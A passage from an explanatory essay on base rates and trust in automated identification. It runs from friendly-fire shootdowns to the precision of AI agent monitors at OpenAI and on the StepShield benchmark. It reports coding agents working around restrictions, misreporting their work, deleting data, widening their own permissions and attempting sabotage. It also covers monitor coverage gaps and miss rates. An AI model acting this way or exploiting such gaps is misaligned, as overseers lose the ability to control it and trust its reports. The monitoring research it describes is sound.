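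A missing reply is evidence about an aircraft only if the ship could have received one. Suppose that enemies never reply and that one friendly aircraft in twenty also fails to reply when the ship's equipment is working. Silence then makes the odds that an aircraft is hostile twenty times higher. But if the ship's equipment isn't working, it receives no replies from friends or enemies, so silence doesn't change the odds. The Gettysburg's equipment was failing intermittently, so silence should have raised the odds, but by less than a factor of twenty. A crew that believed the equipment was working properly would have raised them too much. Someone reviewing an AI agent's work could make a similar mistake if the record of the agent's permissions had stopped updating, because actions approved since then would look unauthorised.

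Other information was missing too. The crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed. The ship had reduced its radar coverage while its helicopter landed, and the early-warning aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. Gettysburg had not taken part in planning that day's strike on Yemen, even though it was in charge of the group's air defence. It had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

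Even so, investigators thought people could have prevented the shootdown. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* (2025) quotes their finding that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly enough to stop a colleague's mistake. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain gave no order to cease or hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

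US Fleet Forces Command's short public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists poor backup, a lack of cohesion and too little joint training. It leaves out the faulty equipment, which the investigation discusses at length. Someone who read only the summary would probably conclude that better teamwork would fix the whole problem.

### Recent losses and early accounts

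The first official explanation of a shootdown can be badly wrong. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compared Crowe's first account of Flight 655 with the inquiry's findings. Crowe had said the aircraft was diving at more than 500 miles an hour outside its normal air corridor, but it was climbing inside the corridor at a lower speed. Explanations of two incidents in 2026 therefore warrant some caution.

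On 2 March 2026, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15Es during Iranian air, missile and drone attacks. All six crew members survived. The statement did not identify the weapon or give a cause, which it said was under investigation. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses the loss as a Patriot error, but finds it unclear why Patriot's software would mistake an F-15 for a ballistic missile. Other reports blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If a fighter pilot fired the shots, the incident may have more in common with the Black Hawk shootdown than with the Patriot errors.

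Less is public about the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December 2026. Its pilot ejected and was in good condition. Central Command said the incident followed Iranian drone and missile threats. Two days later, the Pentagon announced it would replace the term "friendly fire" with "incorrect targeting". Frank's *Pentagon Drops Term ‘Friendly Fire’ After US Fighter Jet Goes Down* reported that another US aircraft was involved, but that officials had not identified it, explained the mistake or said whether anyone fired a weapon. Until officials release those details, the case can't count as evidence for any particular cause.

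Early accounts of the opposite error can be just as unreliable. On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an American outpost in Jordan, and killed three US soldiers. The first press reports, citing officials, said the defenders might have mistaken it for an American drone returning at about the same time. Later reports of the military's initial findings suggested that it had flown too low for the outpost to detect. If so, the defenders never knew the drone was there, and better identification would not have prevented the miss. Stark is a clearer example of misjudgement, since its crew knew about the jet and failed to treat it as a threat.

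### Was it complexity, habit or software?

There are three theories of why such accidents keep happening. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" attributes them to the structure of the system. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody expects, and in a tightly coupled one, each event triggers the next before anyone can step in. As Ding summarises the theory, tight coupling requires central control, while complexity requires decisions by people on the spot who understand the problem. No organisation can fully combine the two, so some accidents are unavoidable.

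Vincennes fits this theory best. The false F-14 reply required unusual weather, a range setting nobody had changed and a military transponder in the wrong place. The reassigned track number, if that account is right, was another surprise. None of these would necessarily have been dangerous alone, but together they left little time for correction. The false missile track behind the Patriot shootdown of an F/A-18 may have been a similar surprise, but tests had already revealed the risk that Patriot would mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile.

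The theory explains the Black Hawk shootdown much less well. Several organisations had to coordinate, so the operation was complex, but it was not tightly coupled. The helicopters were flying away from the area the coalition was protecting and threatened nobody. The mission director told GAO that the F-15s could have flown back to Turkish airspace, refuelled and still caught them. Gettysburg partly fits the theory. Its faults combined in a confusing way, but the crew had been operating with many of them for weeks.

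A theory that calls accidents inevitable is also hard to test, because every accident seems to confirm it. Complex, dangerous systems with long safety records would be evidence against it. Researchers who study "high reliability organisations" have pointed to American aircraft carriers and nuclear submarines, though a good record cannot rule out a rare accident later.

Scott Snook developed his explanation, "practical drift", from the Black Hawk case. ISHN's *Practical drift and writing safety rules* quotes him defining it as the "slow, steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedures". People adjust a rule to suit their own work, nothing goes wrong, and the adjustment becomes normal. This becomes dangerous when they have to work with another group that still relies on the written rule or has adjusted it differently.

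Black Hawk pilots told GAO that they routinely used, inside the no-fly zone, the IFF code meant for flying outside it, and that nobody had told them this was wrong. If GAO is right, this habit didn't cause the missing reply, but it shows how far Army practice had moved from the rules without anyone correcting it.

The fighter pilots' behavior is harder to attribute to drift. They were supposed to report unidentified aircraft to an officer aboard the early-warning aircraft who could stop an attack, and they didn't. A member of the accident board suggested that such reports might no longer have been common practice. But about a week earlier, other F-15 pilots had at first ignored this officer's orders to break off an intercept, and the director of operations had responded by restating the officer's authority. Commanders therefore knew about the problem and had tried to correct it. The task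 force's commander blamed rivalry with F-16 pilots, which would have given the F-15 pilots a motive to break the rule. F-16 pilots had made the operation's only fighter shootdown, and two of them were due in the zone 10 to 15 minutes later.

Deliberate local adaptation also played a part on Vincennes. Rogers moved his best air-warfare officer to a seat beside him and filled that officer's old post with someone inexperienced. Crist considered this tactically sound, but said that under stress it removed a second check on reports to the captain. Gettysburg only partly fits Snook's theory. Its crew had grown used to faulty equipment, and investigators criticised informal communication across the group. But the ship had spent so little time with the carrier that the two may never have had a shared practice to drift from.

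Ding, a political scientist, traces the problem further back, to how the military buys software. American defence projects have traditionally used a "waterfall" process, in which officials specify what a system must do, contractors design and build it, and its future operators try it near the end. By then, changing the basic design is slow and expensive. Ding argues that this process produces confusing displays, hides problems that users would have noticed and leaves known faults in place.

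His best evidence comes from Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, asked for a display showing whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, but he lost the argument. Operators had to work out the change during battle by comparing altitude readings taken at different times. Jaffe recalls that the Navy's review of the software requirements ended in a single meeting of a few hours. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into the same kind of indicator for the ship's large screens.

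It is less certain that the indicator would have saved Flight 655. An extra symbol on the adviser's console would not have helped if he never looked at it. If the symbol had appeared on the large screens, Rogers might have noticed that it contradicted what he was hearing. But if Crowe was right that the altitude made little difference, Rogers would probably have fired anyway.

Software also contributed to the Gettysburg shootdown. Navy officials told TWZ that the ship's trouble getting IFF to work with other systems was fleet-wide. This supports the view that the cause lay partly in development, although a software flaw doesn't explain why the new watch hadn't heard about the fault. There is little sign that software contributed in the Black Hawk case, unless it caused the missing IFF replies.

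These theories are compatible. Ding argues that poor development can create the complexity that Perrow describes. The theories differ most clearly over whether anyone could have seen the accident coming. On Perrow's theory, the accident should come as a surprise, whereas Snook and Ding point to problems that someone could have noticed earlier. In most of these cases, someone had noticed a problem beforehand. Jaffe had asked for the altitude indicator, the coalition's commanders had complained about the F-15 pilots, and sailors on Gettysburg knew that their IFF was unreliable.

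Hindsight may exaggerate this pattern, because investigators look for ignored warnings after an accident and do not count the warnings that came to nothing. Some evidence about Aegis avoids this problem. Congress's auditors did the interviews for a report on its testing between September 1987 and March 1988, before the shootdown, although they published the report three weeks after it. They found that the tests had been unrealistic, and that crews could predict roughly when a simulated threat would appear, what type it would be and which direction it would come from.

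## Why are most alarms false when the target is rare?

The crews in those Aegis tests knew a threat was coming, so they had good reason to believe an alarm. On an ordinary patrol, nearly every contact is harmless, so the same alarm from the same equipment is much more likely to be false. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, depends on both the detector and the base rate, the share of observed cases that are real targets. If real targets are rare enough, even a very good detector raises mostly false alarms, because it has so many more harmless cases to get wrong.

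### Working out precision

Suppose a detector checks 10,000 cases, of which 100 are real threats. It flags 90% of the threats and 5% of the 9,900 harmless cases. That makes 90 correct alerts and 495 false ones, so its precision is 90 ÷ 585, or about 15%, even though it classifies about 95% of all cases correctly.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, does the same sum for any numbers. Let *p* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate (the share of real threats that the detector flags, or one minus the miss rate) and *f* the false-alarm rate. Correct alerts then make up *p* × *d* of all cases, and false alarms make up (1 − *p*) × *f*:

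precision = (*p* × *d*) ÷ (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

The rule is easier to use with odds:

odds that an alert is correct = *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) × *d* ÷ *f*

The first part, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), is the odds of a real threat before the detector runs. The second, *d* ÷ *f*, is the likelihood ratio, or how many times as likely the detector is to flag a real threat as a harmless case. Here it is 18, so an alert changes the odds from 1 to 99 to 18 to 99. The missing IFF reply in the Gettysburg example had a likelihood ratio of 20.

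An alert is as likely to be correct as false when the false-alarm rate *f* equals *d* × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), where *d* is the detection rate and *p* is the base rate. When targets are rare and the detection rate is high, this threshold is close to the base rate. If one case in a thousand is a real threat, most alerts will be false once the detector flags more than about one in a thousand harmless cases. Raising the detection rate from 90% to 100% improves the odds that an alert is correct by only a ninth, whereas halving the false-alarm rate doubles them.

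Stefan Axelsson's 2000 paper *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* applied this reasoning to intrusion detection, the automatic search for break-ins in a computer system's logs. The base-rate fallacy is judging evidence without considering how rare the target is. Axelsson imagined a system that produced a million log records a day, about 20 of them from attacks. A detector that caught all 20 and flagged only one in 100,000 harmless records would still raise ten false alarms a day, so a third of its alerts would be wrong. He concluded that such detectors were limited mainly by how well they suppressed false alarms, rather than by how well they recognised attacks.

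### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

Patriot's record in 2003 looks excellent or poor depending on whether its errors are counted per flight or per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, or individual flights, and Patriot shot down two of the aircraft, a rate of one per 20,500 sorties. But Patriot engaged only nine real missiles, so those two aircraft made up 2 of its 11 engagements.

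A small change in the error rate would have greatly changed the share of Patriot's engagements that were mistakes. If Patriot had fired at one friendly sortie in 1,000, it would have engaged 41 friendly aircraft and nine missiles, so only 18% of its engagements would have been against the enemy. At nine sorties in 41,000, or about one in 4,600, half of its engagements would have been mistakes.

A sortie is only a rough unit here, because many aircraft never came near a Patriot battery, while others passed several. The Defense Science Board put the number of possible sightings of friendly aircraft by Patriot units in the millions, which would make the error rate per sighting far lower than one in 20,500. The figure of 2 in 11 does not depend on the choice of unit, but with so few engagements, chance could easily have made it 1 in 11 or 4 in 11.

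Patriot crews also did not fire at everything the system labeled a missile. The day after Patriot shot down the F/A-18, one battery's display showed fifteen missiles at once. The crew ignored them, and they were probably friendly aircraft. Those fifteen labels alone outnumber the nine missiles that Patriot engaged in the whole campaign, so the precision of its labels must have been well below the 82% precision of its engagements. Nobody has published a full count of the labels.

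The arithmetic supports the Board's view that Patriot's automatic protocol suited a war with heavy missile attacks. If Patriot had made the same two mistakes but faced 500 incoming missiles, more than 99% of its engagements would have been correct. It would have deserved much more trust in that war than in the actual one, even with the same error rate.

### The same AI monitor at different base rates

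AI monitors have a similar problem, and tests can hide it by including a far larger share of rogue runs than a real workplace would. *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 9,429 coding-agent runs, which language models wrote from patterns in 127 security incidents, such as an agent deleting a database or giving itself wider permissions. The main test used 108 rogue runs and 108 harmless ones with the same tasks.

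Their main AI monitor used GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, to judge each step of a run. It flagged 95.4% of the rogue runs and 5.6% of the harmless ones, producing 103 correct alerts and six false alarms. Its precision was therefore 94%, but half of the test runs were rogue.

Felicia and colleagues recalculated the precision for a base rate of 8.1%, the share of rogue runs in their larger test set, and got about 60%. They considered 8.1% conservative because reported failure rates on other benchmarks were 24% or more. But those benchmarks were designed to provoke failures or harmful behaviour, and agents doing routine work probably go rogue much less often. If one run in 10,000 is rogue, the monitor will raise about 560 false alarms for each rogue run, whether or not it catches that run. Its precision is then about 0.2%, or one correct alert in 590.

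The table repeats the calculation for other base rates and adds a second monitor, built on OpenAI's o4-mini, which flagged 88% of rogue runs and 0.9% of harmless ones. The last column gives the false-alarm rate the first monitor would need for half its alerts to be correct.

| Base rate | Precision, GPT-4.1-mini | Precision, o4-mini | False-alarm rate for even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 99% | 95% |
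| 8.1% | 60% | 90% | 8.4% |
| 1% | 15% | 50% | 0.96% |
| 0.1% | 1.7% | 8.9% | 0.095% |
| 0.01% | 0.17% | 1.0% | 0.0095% |

The o4-mini monitor misses more than twice as many rogue runs, but its alerts are much more likely to be correct at every realistic base rate. The detection rate is a poor guide by itself. A third detector, which searched for 847 suspicious text patterns, caught 86% of rogue runs, nearly as many as o4-mini, but also flagged 78% of harmless runs. Its likelihood ratio was 1.1, so an alert from it was very weak evidence that a run was rogue.

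At a base rate of one in 10,000, the GPT-4.1-mini monitor would have to flag no more than about one harmless run in 10,500 for an alarm to have even odds of being correct. Its measured rate was nearly 600 times higher, and 108 harmless runs are too few to detect a rate that low. The 0.9% for o4-mini comes from a single false alarm, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 5%. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor met the one-in-10,500 standard, a developer would need about 31,000 harmless runs without a false alarm.

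The false-alarm rate also depends on which harmless runs the monitor reads. On a larger set of 1,278 runs, the GPT-4.1-mini monitor flagged 36.4% of harmless runs and caught only 62% of rogue ones. At a base rate of 8.1%, its precision would be 13% instead of 60%. Felicia and colleagues give more weight to the smaller set because they think the harmless runs in the larger one were artificially hard for this monitor. It is unclear which set is closer to real work. Most everyday runs contain nothing that resembles misconduct, which should make them easier to clear, but they acknowledge that their generated runs are tidier than real logs.

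### OpenAI's monitor for its coding agents

OpenAI has published figures from monitoring its employees' coding agents. *OpenAI Uses GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents, Revealing Misalignment Risks* (Shapiro, 2026) reports that the company began with these agents because they can reach internal systems and read the code behind their own safeguards. The monitor is OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, set to its highest reasoning effort. It receives the complete record of a session, including the agent's reasoning, messages, tool calls, and tool results, and assesses whether the agent did what the user intended and followed the company's security and compliance rules. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigns a category and a severity and alerts safety and security staff to possible problems.

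In about five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to staff for review. None reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for serious misconduct such as coherent scheming, where an agent covertly pursues its own aims. IT Brief UK reports the same counts. Many of the moderate alerts came from red-teaming, in which OpenAI's staff deliberately provoked misconduct.

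If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million and each conversation counts as one run, at most about one run in 20,000 triggered a moderate alert. On the same traffic, a monitor that flagged 5.6% of harmless runs would have raised more than a million false alarms. The comparison is somewhat unfair to StepShield because StepShield counted every flag, while OpenAI's figure leaves out low-severity ones.

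The base rate in this traffic depends on what counts as a target. OpenAI described three kinds of misbehaviour as common: working around restrictions, misreporting what the agent had done, and hiding uncertainty from the user. By "common" it meant that each occurred in less than 1% of traffic. Destructive actions, such as permanently deleting stored data, were rare, and OpenAI had seen sabotage and scheming only in artificial tests. The base rate for a monitor that covers all misbehaviour could therefore be nearly one run in a hundred, but a monitor for scheming would have no confirmed cases to detect in this traffic.

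Developers can also change the base rate. OpenAI found that the wording of one of its prompts had encouraged agents to work around restrictions. After it revised the prompt, agents did this less often but did not stop.

Neither account gives the number of correct alerts among the 1,000, so the monitor's precision is unknown. Red-teaming would make any such figure harder to interpret, because it added targets that ordinary work did not contain. If 600 of the alerts came from red-teaming and were all correct, and 100 of the other 400 were correct, precision would be 70% overall but only 25% in ordinary work.

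Misses are even harder to count. OpenAI reported that the monitor had flagged every incident that employees reported independently, as well as some they had not. This is encouraging, but it does not show that the monitor missed nothing. Employees report what they notice, and misconduct that is obvious to them is probably obvious to the monitor too. If 20 of 100 incidents are obvious and 80 are subtle, and employees report ten of the obvious ones, a monitor that flags only the 20 obvious incidents will catch everything employees reported but miss 80% of the total.

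Comparing two searches can reveal what both missed, but only if the searches are independent. If employees reported ten incidents chosen at random from all that occurred, and the monitor had flagged eight of them, its detection rate would probably be around 80%. Even if it had flagged all ten, the rate would be uncertain, since a monitor that detects 74% of incidents has a one-in-twenty chance of flagging all ten. The uncertainty is greater in practice because employees' reports are not a random selection.

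Reviewers could instead read a random sample of the runs that the monitor did not flag. This avoids the bias, but if one run in 10,000 is rogue and the monitor misses half of the rogue runs, reviewers must read about 20,000 unflagged runs to find one miss. Planting known cases takes less reading. In one such test, an agent tried to slip sabotage into proposed changes to OpenAI's code, and the monitor caught every attempt. OpenAI considered that test unrealistically easy and acknowledged that it could not yet confidently estimate how much the monitor missed in real traffic.

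A monitor also misses everything that never reaches it. In March 2026, OpenAI said that its monitor failed to cover less than 0.1% of traffic. That summer, two outside researchers tested the system for three weeks with access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and staff (Rein and Kaufman, *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, 2026). They estimated that on the order of 10% of eligible traffic from OpenAI's internal Codex coding agents probably went unmonitored between May and July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026). If a monitor reads only 90% of runs and catches 95% of the rogue runs it reads, it catches about 86% of rogue runs overall.

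By October, OpenAI had moved to a system with several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists probes of a model's internal activity, a reviewing model, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, followed by a human response. It also lists tests on recorded incidents and audits of internal traffic, both of which can uncover cases the system missed.

Layering monitors helps when targets are rare because each monitor raises the base rate of rogue runs for the next. In 10,000 runs with one rogue, StepShield's GPT-4.1-mini monitor flags about 561. If the o4-mini monitor then checks only those, about six alerts remain, and roughly one in seven is correct, compared with one in 590 after the first check. But the pair misses 16% of rogue runs, more than either monitor would alone. The calculation also assumes that the two monitors make independent mistakes,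 whereas the mistakes of the two Patriot batteries before the F/A-18's loss were not independent.

### How many false alarms is one catch worth?

A monitor with a precision of 0.2% is wrong in nearly everything it reports, but whether it is useful depends on how much harm each kind of error does. As in the Vincennes example, let *M* be the harm from a miss and *F* the harm from a false alarm. Acting on a suspicion does less harm on average when the odds of a real threat exceed *F* ÷ *M*.

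Evidence changes the odds by its likelihood ratio. If *p* is again the base rate, the odds after seeing the evidence are the likelihood ratio × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). Setting this above *F* ÷ *M* and rearranging gives the threshold:

flag a case when its likelihood ratio > (1 − *p*) ÷ *p* × *F* ÷ *M*

The rarer the target, the stronger the evidence needed to justify an alarm. That evidence can be weaker when a miss is worse than a false alarm, so for serious threats the two effects may largely cancel out.

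Suppose that one run in 10,000 is rogue, that reviewing a run costs $50, and that an uncaught rogue run does $1 million of damage on average. The threshold is then 9,999 × 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or about 0.5. An alert from the GPT-4.1-mini monitor has a likelihood ratio of 17, far above the threshold. Reviewers would spend about $29,000 on 590 alerts to find one rogue run, and would prevent an average of $1 million in damage. Without the monitor, they would have to review 10,000 runs and spend $500,000 to find one. A run the monitor clears has a likelihood ratio of about 0.05, which is below the threshold, so they can reasonably skip it.

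With these costs, a monitor whose alerts are false 99.8% of the time is very useful. But if a rogue run does only $10,000 of damage, the threshold likelihood ratio rises to 50, and reviewing the GPT-4.1-mini monitor's alerts costs more than it saves. The o4-mini monitor's alerts, with a likelihood ratio of about 98, are still worth reading.

The threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. If wrongly shutting down an agent costs $5,000 in lost work, and a rogue run does $1 million of damage, the threshold for a shutdown is again 50. The same GPT-4.1-mini alert would justify a review but not an automatic shutdown. Likewise, Patriot's missile symbol could have been good enough to justify a closer look at a track but not a launch. Launching on a false alarm can kill a friendly crew, and very few threats are bad enough to justify that risk at a precision of 0.2%.

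The formula relies on three assumptions that may not hold. The first is that each review costs the same, however many there are, but a million false alarms in five months, at ten minutes each, would take about 250 full-time reviewers. The second is that reviewers read the five-hundredth alert as carefully as the first, which is doubtful when almost all the earlier ones were false. The third is that catching a rogue run prevents the damage. If the monitor reports half an hour after the run has ended, *M* should include only the damage that a reviewer can still prevent or undo, which may be much less than $1 million.

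### When nobody knows the base rate

The most uncertain number in the formula is usually *p*, the base rate. With a $50 review and $1 million of damage, the threshold likelihood ratio is 0.05 if the base rate is one in 1,000 and 50 if it is one in a million. An alert with a likelihood ratio of 17 is worth reviewing only in the first case, and a developer may have no good way to tell which case applies.

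A developer cannot reliably estimate the base rate by subtracting the expected number of false alarms from the total number of alerts, because the false-alarm rate is too uncertain. If the GPT-4.1-mini monitor flagged 5.61% of runs and its false-alarm rate were exactly 5.60%, the excess would imply that about one run in 9,000 was rogue. But a test on 108 harmless runs cannot distinguish a false-alarm rate of 5.6% from one of 3% or 11%, and that uncertainty is hundreds of times larger than the base rate the developer is trying to find.

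OpenAI's count of zero at the highest severity is somewhat more informative. If the monitor would have caught every such run, finding none in 20 million makes a base rate above one in 7 million unlikely. If it would have caught only one in ten, that upper limit rises to about one in 700,000. The limit depends on the miss rate, which OpenAI could not estimate.

It also applies only to the models and tasks of those five months. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported in July that a new model, trained for long-running tasks, had failed in ways the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access to it. OpenAI later confirmed that other models, running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation, had broken into third-party systems. A base rate measured on one model can be a poor guide to the next, even if the earlier count was correct.

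In air defense, the share of contacts that are hostile can change even faster, jumping within minutes when a raid begins. Moving from weapons tight to weapons free is a crude way to lower the threshold for firing in response. Intelligence warnings also help crews adjust, but they can be wrong or too vague to apply to a particular aircraft. The warning of an attack around the Fourth of July gave the crew of the Vincennes a reason to raise its estimate that a contact was hostile for every contact that weekend, including an airliner.

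A developer who is unsure of the base rate, *p*, can try the whole plausible range. If a review costs $50 and the damage would be $1 million, an o4-mini alert is worth reading at any base rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million, so that decision doesn't require a more precise estimate. Developers also don't need the base rate to rank alerts. If reviewers can read 200 runs a day, and all runs are equally likely to be rogue beforehand, they should read the 200 with the highest likelihood ratios. They do need an estimate of *p* to decide whether 200 is enough.

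## What have experiments on combat identification aids found about trust?

The calculations above assume that a reviewer gives each alert the weight it deserves. But the weight people give an alert depends on how much they trust the machine, and they can trust it too much or too little. Researchers in the United States and Canada have studied this with soldiers, students and other volunteers who used an automated aid to identify enemies. People generally followed an aid more sensibly when someone told them how often it was right, and they were bad at working that out from experience.

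### Trusting the alert and trusting the silence

Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable a system is in the situation at hand. University of Michigan's *Supporting Trust Calibration and Attention Management in Human-Machine Teams* describes how people who trust a machine too much leave it unattended for too long, while those who trust it too little supervise it so much that their other work suffers.

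The same person can make both mistakes with the same system. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes compliance (acting when an aid raises an alert) from reliance (relaxing when it is silent). A reviewer who has stopped reading alerts but still assumes that unflagged runs are safe shows low compliance and high reliance, and so checks neither flagged nor unflagged runs.

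Compliance should depend on the aid's precision, so it should fall after a false alarm. Reliance should depend on how many of the silent cases are really harmless, so it should fall after a miss. People may not keep the two separate, since a run of false alarms could make someone doubt the aid altogether. *Providing Evidence of a Multiple-Process Model of Trust in Automation* (2009) describes an experiment in which participants looked for an enemy target in a series of images. An aid gave its recommendation before each image, and the experimenters varied how often it was wrong and whether its errors were misses or false alarms. They compared four models of trust, and only a model with several separate processes fitted what people did. A single overall level of trust that rose and fell with the aid's record could not explain their behavior.

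### Why "unknown" is the hard label

Engineers have adapted IFF for infantry. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, describes a system with a laser interrogator on the soldier's rifle and a transponder on every friendly helmet. As with aircraft, a target that does not reply may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a broken transponder, so the accurate label is "unknown".

Even with the same equipment, the chance that an "unknown" target is an enemy depends on the mix of enemies and friends in the area. Suppose that a fifth of friendly transponders fail. Among 50 enemies and 50 friends, the aid labels all 50 enemies and 10 of the friends "unknown", so 83% of the "unknown" targets are enemies. Among 5 enemies and 95 friends, it labels all 5 enemies and 19 of the friends "unknown", so only 21% are enemies, and a soldier who treats every "unknown" target as an enemy will be wrong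 about four times in five.

The aid's overall accuracy doesn't show this. If "unknown" counts as a verdict of "enemy", the aid is right about 90 people out of 100 in the first case and 81 in the second, and almost all of those 81 are friends who replied.

Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, tested two such aids in a modified computer game. Their 24 volunteers, research staff and students, guarded a checkpoint while armed figures walked past one at a time. Friends and enemies differed in their weapons, their uniforms, how they walked and whether they were aiming a rifle. In one condition, the volunteers had no aid. In another, a light on the rifle turned blue if the figure they checked was a friend and stayed dark otherwise. In the third, they could call up a map showing each friendly soldier as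 a blue dot, a system known as blue-force tracking.

With either aid, the volunteers shot a larger share of enemies and a smaller share of friends, and neither aid did significantly better than the other. But the rifle light never failed and nobody at the checkpoint was a civilian, so an unlit light always meant an enemy. The result shows how much an aid can help when "unknown" can only mean an enemy.

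A second experiment made the map ambiguous by having its dots lag ten seconds behind the soldiers they represented, so a moving friend would be somewhere the map showed nobody. Participants still shot more than 90% of the enemies, but they also shot many more friends, apparently because they took an empty spot on the map as a sign of an enemy. The crew of the Gettysburg made a similar mistake when they interpreted a missing IFF reply as though their own equipment were working.

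Participants shot about as many friends when they had been told about the lag as when they had not, and fewer once the map returned to real time. The order of the blocks may partly explain why telling them did not help, because the warning always came after a block without one and participants may have kept a habit they had just formed. The warning was also hard to use. To allow for a ten-second lag, participants had to work out where the figure in front of the rifle had been ten seconds earlier and look for a dot there, while under instructions to stop every enemy as quickly as possible. Bryant and Smith had stressed urgency because people in pilot studies were too cautious for fear of shooting friends.

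Expectations also affect how people read an ambiguous target. Bryant describes another experiment, in which 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village. Before some blocks of encounters, they read a warning of a general threat in the area. After these warnings they were more likely to report enemies, but not significantly better at recognising real ones. They also mistook slightly more friends and civilians for enemies, though this effect was marginal. The participants had no transponder aid, but the pattern is still what one would expect from a crew like that of the Vincennes, which had a vague warning of an attack and a contact it could not identify.

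### After the aid makes a mistake

People who use an aid for long enough see it fail. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) tested how seeing errors affects trust, in three studies with students at Cameron University in Oklahoma. With help from an automated aid, the students judged whether slides of terrain at nearby Fort Sill showed a camouflaged soldier. At first they assumed the aid was trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted it even when it was reliable.

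Explaining to students why the aid might make mistakes reversed this. They trusted the aid more and followed it more often, whether or not that trust was warranted. Knowing the cause of an error seems to have led them to excuse it, although they couldn't tell from the cause how often the aid would make another.

The same thing could easily happen with an AI monitor. A reviewer might learn that the monitor tends to flag agents that change file permissions for legitimate reasons. This knowledge is useful if it helps the reviewer decide which alerts to doubt, but harmful if it only makes the reviewer trust the monitor more, because the monitor may have other faults and may also miss a great deal.

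The students in Dzindolet and colleagues' experiments gave up on good aids after watching them fail, which is evidence that people don't simply defer to machines. Patriot crews, whose training had taught them to trust the software, deferred too much. Both groups' trust was poorly calibrated, and a developer who corrected for only one of these errors could make the other worse.

### Telling people how reliable the aid is

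Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested the most direct remedy, telling people how reliable the aid was. Twenty-four participants did a simulated identification task with and without the rifle-mounted type of aid. The aid was more reliable in some blocks than in others, and the researchers told half of the participants its reliability.

To judge whether someone follows an aid too much or too little, researchers need to know what following it the right amount would look like. Wang and colleagues used signal detection theory, which splits performance into two parts. Sensitivity is how well a person can tell enemies from friends. Response bias is how ready the person is to shoot regardless of who the target is. Both come from the hit rate *H*, the share of enemies shot, and the false-alarm rate *A*, the share of friends shot:

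- sensitivity = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*A*)
- readiness to shoot = ½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*A*)]

Here *z* converts a rate into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who shoots 84% of enemies and 16% of friends has a sensitivity of about 2 and no bias. Someone who shoots 98% of enemies and 50% of friends has about the same sensitivity but a strong bias towards shooting.

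An aid's label should change the bias by an amount that depends on the label's reliability. Suppose that shooting a friend and sparing an enemy are equally bad. If 80% of "unknown" targets are enemies, the odds that a target is an enemy are 4 to 1, so a participant should shoot unless the target's appearance is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy. If only 60% are enemies, that threshold falls to 1.5 times. Comparing the participant's actual bias with the ideal one shows whether the participant gives the label too much weight or too little.

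By this measure, participants who knew the aid's reliability adjusted to it better than those who did not. Bryant reports that participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. Their beliefs about it correlated with how much they trusted the aid, and their trust correlated with how much they followed it, but their beliefs were not strongly correlated with their behaviour. Bryant takes this to mean that people act on a feeling of trust in the aid, and that their estimate of its accuracy affects their actions only through that feeling.

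That is plausible, but a small study would be likely to find a weak link between belief and behaviour anyway. If belief and trust had a correlation of 0.5, trust and behaviour did too, and belief affected behaviour only through trust, then the correlation between belief and behaviour would be 0.25. With 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant. The finding that disclosure helped is firmer, because the experimenters controlled who received the number.

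How the display shows the reliability figure also matters. Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson, whose full paper came out in 2011, compared a graphic that dimmed and broke up as reliability fell with a display that showed reliability as a proportion. They also varied whether this information was part of the friend-or-unknown signal or separate from it. According to Bryant's summary, participants told friend from enemy better with the degrading graphic, and followed the aid more appropriately when the signal and its reliability were in one place. A reliability figure in a manual or on another screen is probably less useful than the same figure shown with the aid's identification.

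Most of these experiments used a computer screen and people who were in no danger. *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (Kogler, 2003) came closer to real conditions. Twelve military police soldiers fired live ammunition at friendly and threatening targets, using rifles with an identification aid that was either 100% or 60% reliable and goggles that let through different amounts of light. The aid's reliability had a large effect on how many friendly targets the soldiers shot, and the size of this effect depended on how well they could see. Kogler found no significant effect on the number of threats they missed, but with twelve soldiers the experiment could have failed to detect a moderate effect.

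### Later studies of trust

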